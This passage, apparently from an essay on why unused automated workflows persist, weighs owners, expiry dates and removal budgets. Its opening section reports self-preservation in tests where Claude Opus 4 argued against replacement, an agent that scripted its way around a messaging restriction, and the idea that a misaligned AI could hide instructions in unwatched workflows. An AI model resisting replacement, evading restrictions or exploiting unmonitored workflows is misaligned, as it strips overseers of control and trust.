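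A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, would benefit from workflows that nobody watches. The weekly report has a working login and runs on a schedule, so an agent that maintained it could add its own instructions with little chance of anyone reading them.

Some evidence suggests that AI models may resist being replaced. Anthropic reports that in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. The model strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the test left it no other option. The scenarios were artificial and concerned the model's own survival, so they don't show that an agent would try to preserve a workflow.

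A participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues described a case closer to everyday work, in which an agent in a live product spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. The agent was apparently trying to complete a task, not to protect itself. Neither account shows an AI system keeping a useless workflow running for its own purposes, so for now they are a reason for caution but don't explain why automation persists.

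### Owners, expiry dates and removal budgets

Companies could address different parts of the problem by naming an owner for every workflow, setting expiry dates or paying for removals centrally.

Naming an owner gives someone the authority to switch the report off. But if that person loses only 36 seconds a week to it, they have no more reason to remove it than any other recipient does. Agents also handle the breakages that would once have taught the owner how the report worked. The owner would learn more if agents had to stop and ask whenever they needed information that nobody had written down. For example, an agent about to add refunds to the total would have to ask whether they belonged there, and the answer would become part of the record. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 83.5% of practitioners rated this kind of pause effective.

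Expiry dates help when nobody considers removing a workflow. They replace the interruptions that agents eliminate. They suit the worthless report well because nobody has to investigate it, though the 5% risk of a failure remains.

An expiry date will achieve little if an agent can renew the workflow, so a person who uses the output should have to approve the renewal. A convenient time to ask is when a model is withdrawn. A company could forbid its agents to move a workflow to a new model until somebody confirmed that they still wanted it, which would prompt a review every year or two. Scripts that don't use a model would need their own expiry dates.

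A removal budget is the most direct remedy when no recipient gains enough to act. In the example, the central team recovers its time in about a year, but only 1 of the 11 expected hours per report goes to investigation, and the other 10 go to fixing failures. If the team removed 100 such reports, it would spend about 100 hours investigating, and the company would expect five failures that took a total of 1,000 hours to fix.

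If the budget covered only the first 100 hours, other departments would have to deal with the failures. A budget that also paid for repairs would give the team a reason to run trial shutdowns first.

None of these remedies can recover the reason for leaving out refunds once everyone has forgotten it, which is why Storey wants people to record reasons early. Doing so should be easier for the weekly report than it used to be, because an analyst who asks an agent for the script already has to describe it. The analyst could add a sentence explaining why refunds are left out, and the company could store the request with the code. The company should also record which explanations came from a person, so that a later agent doesn't mistake another agent's guess for the analyst's reason.
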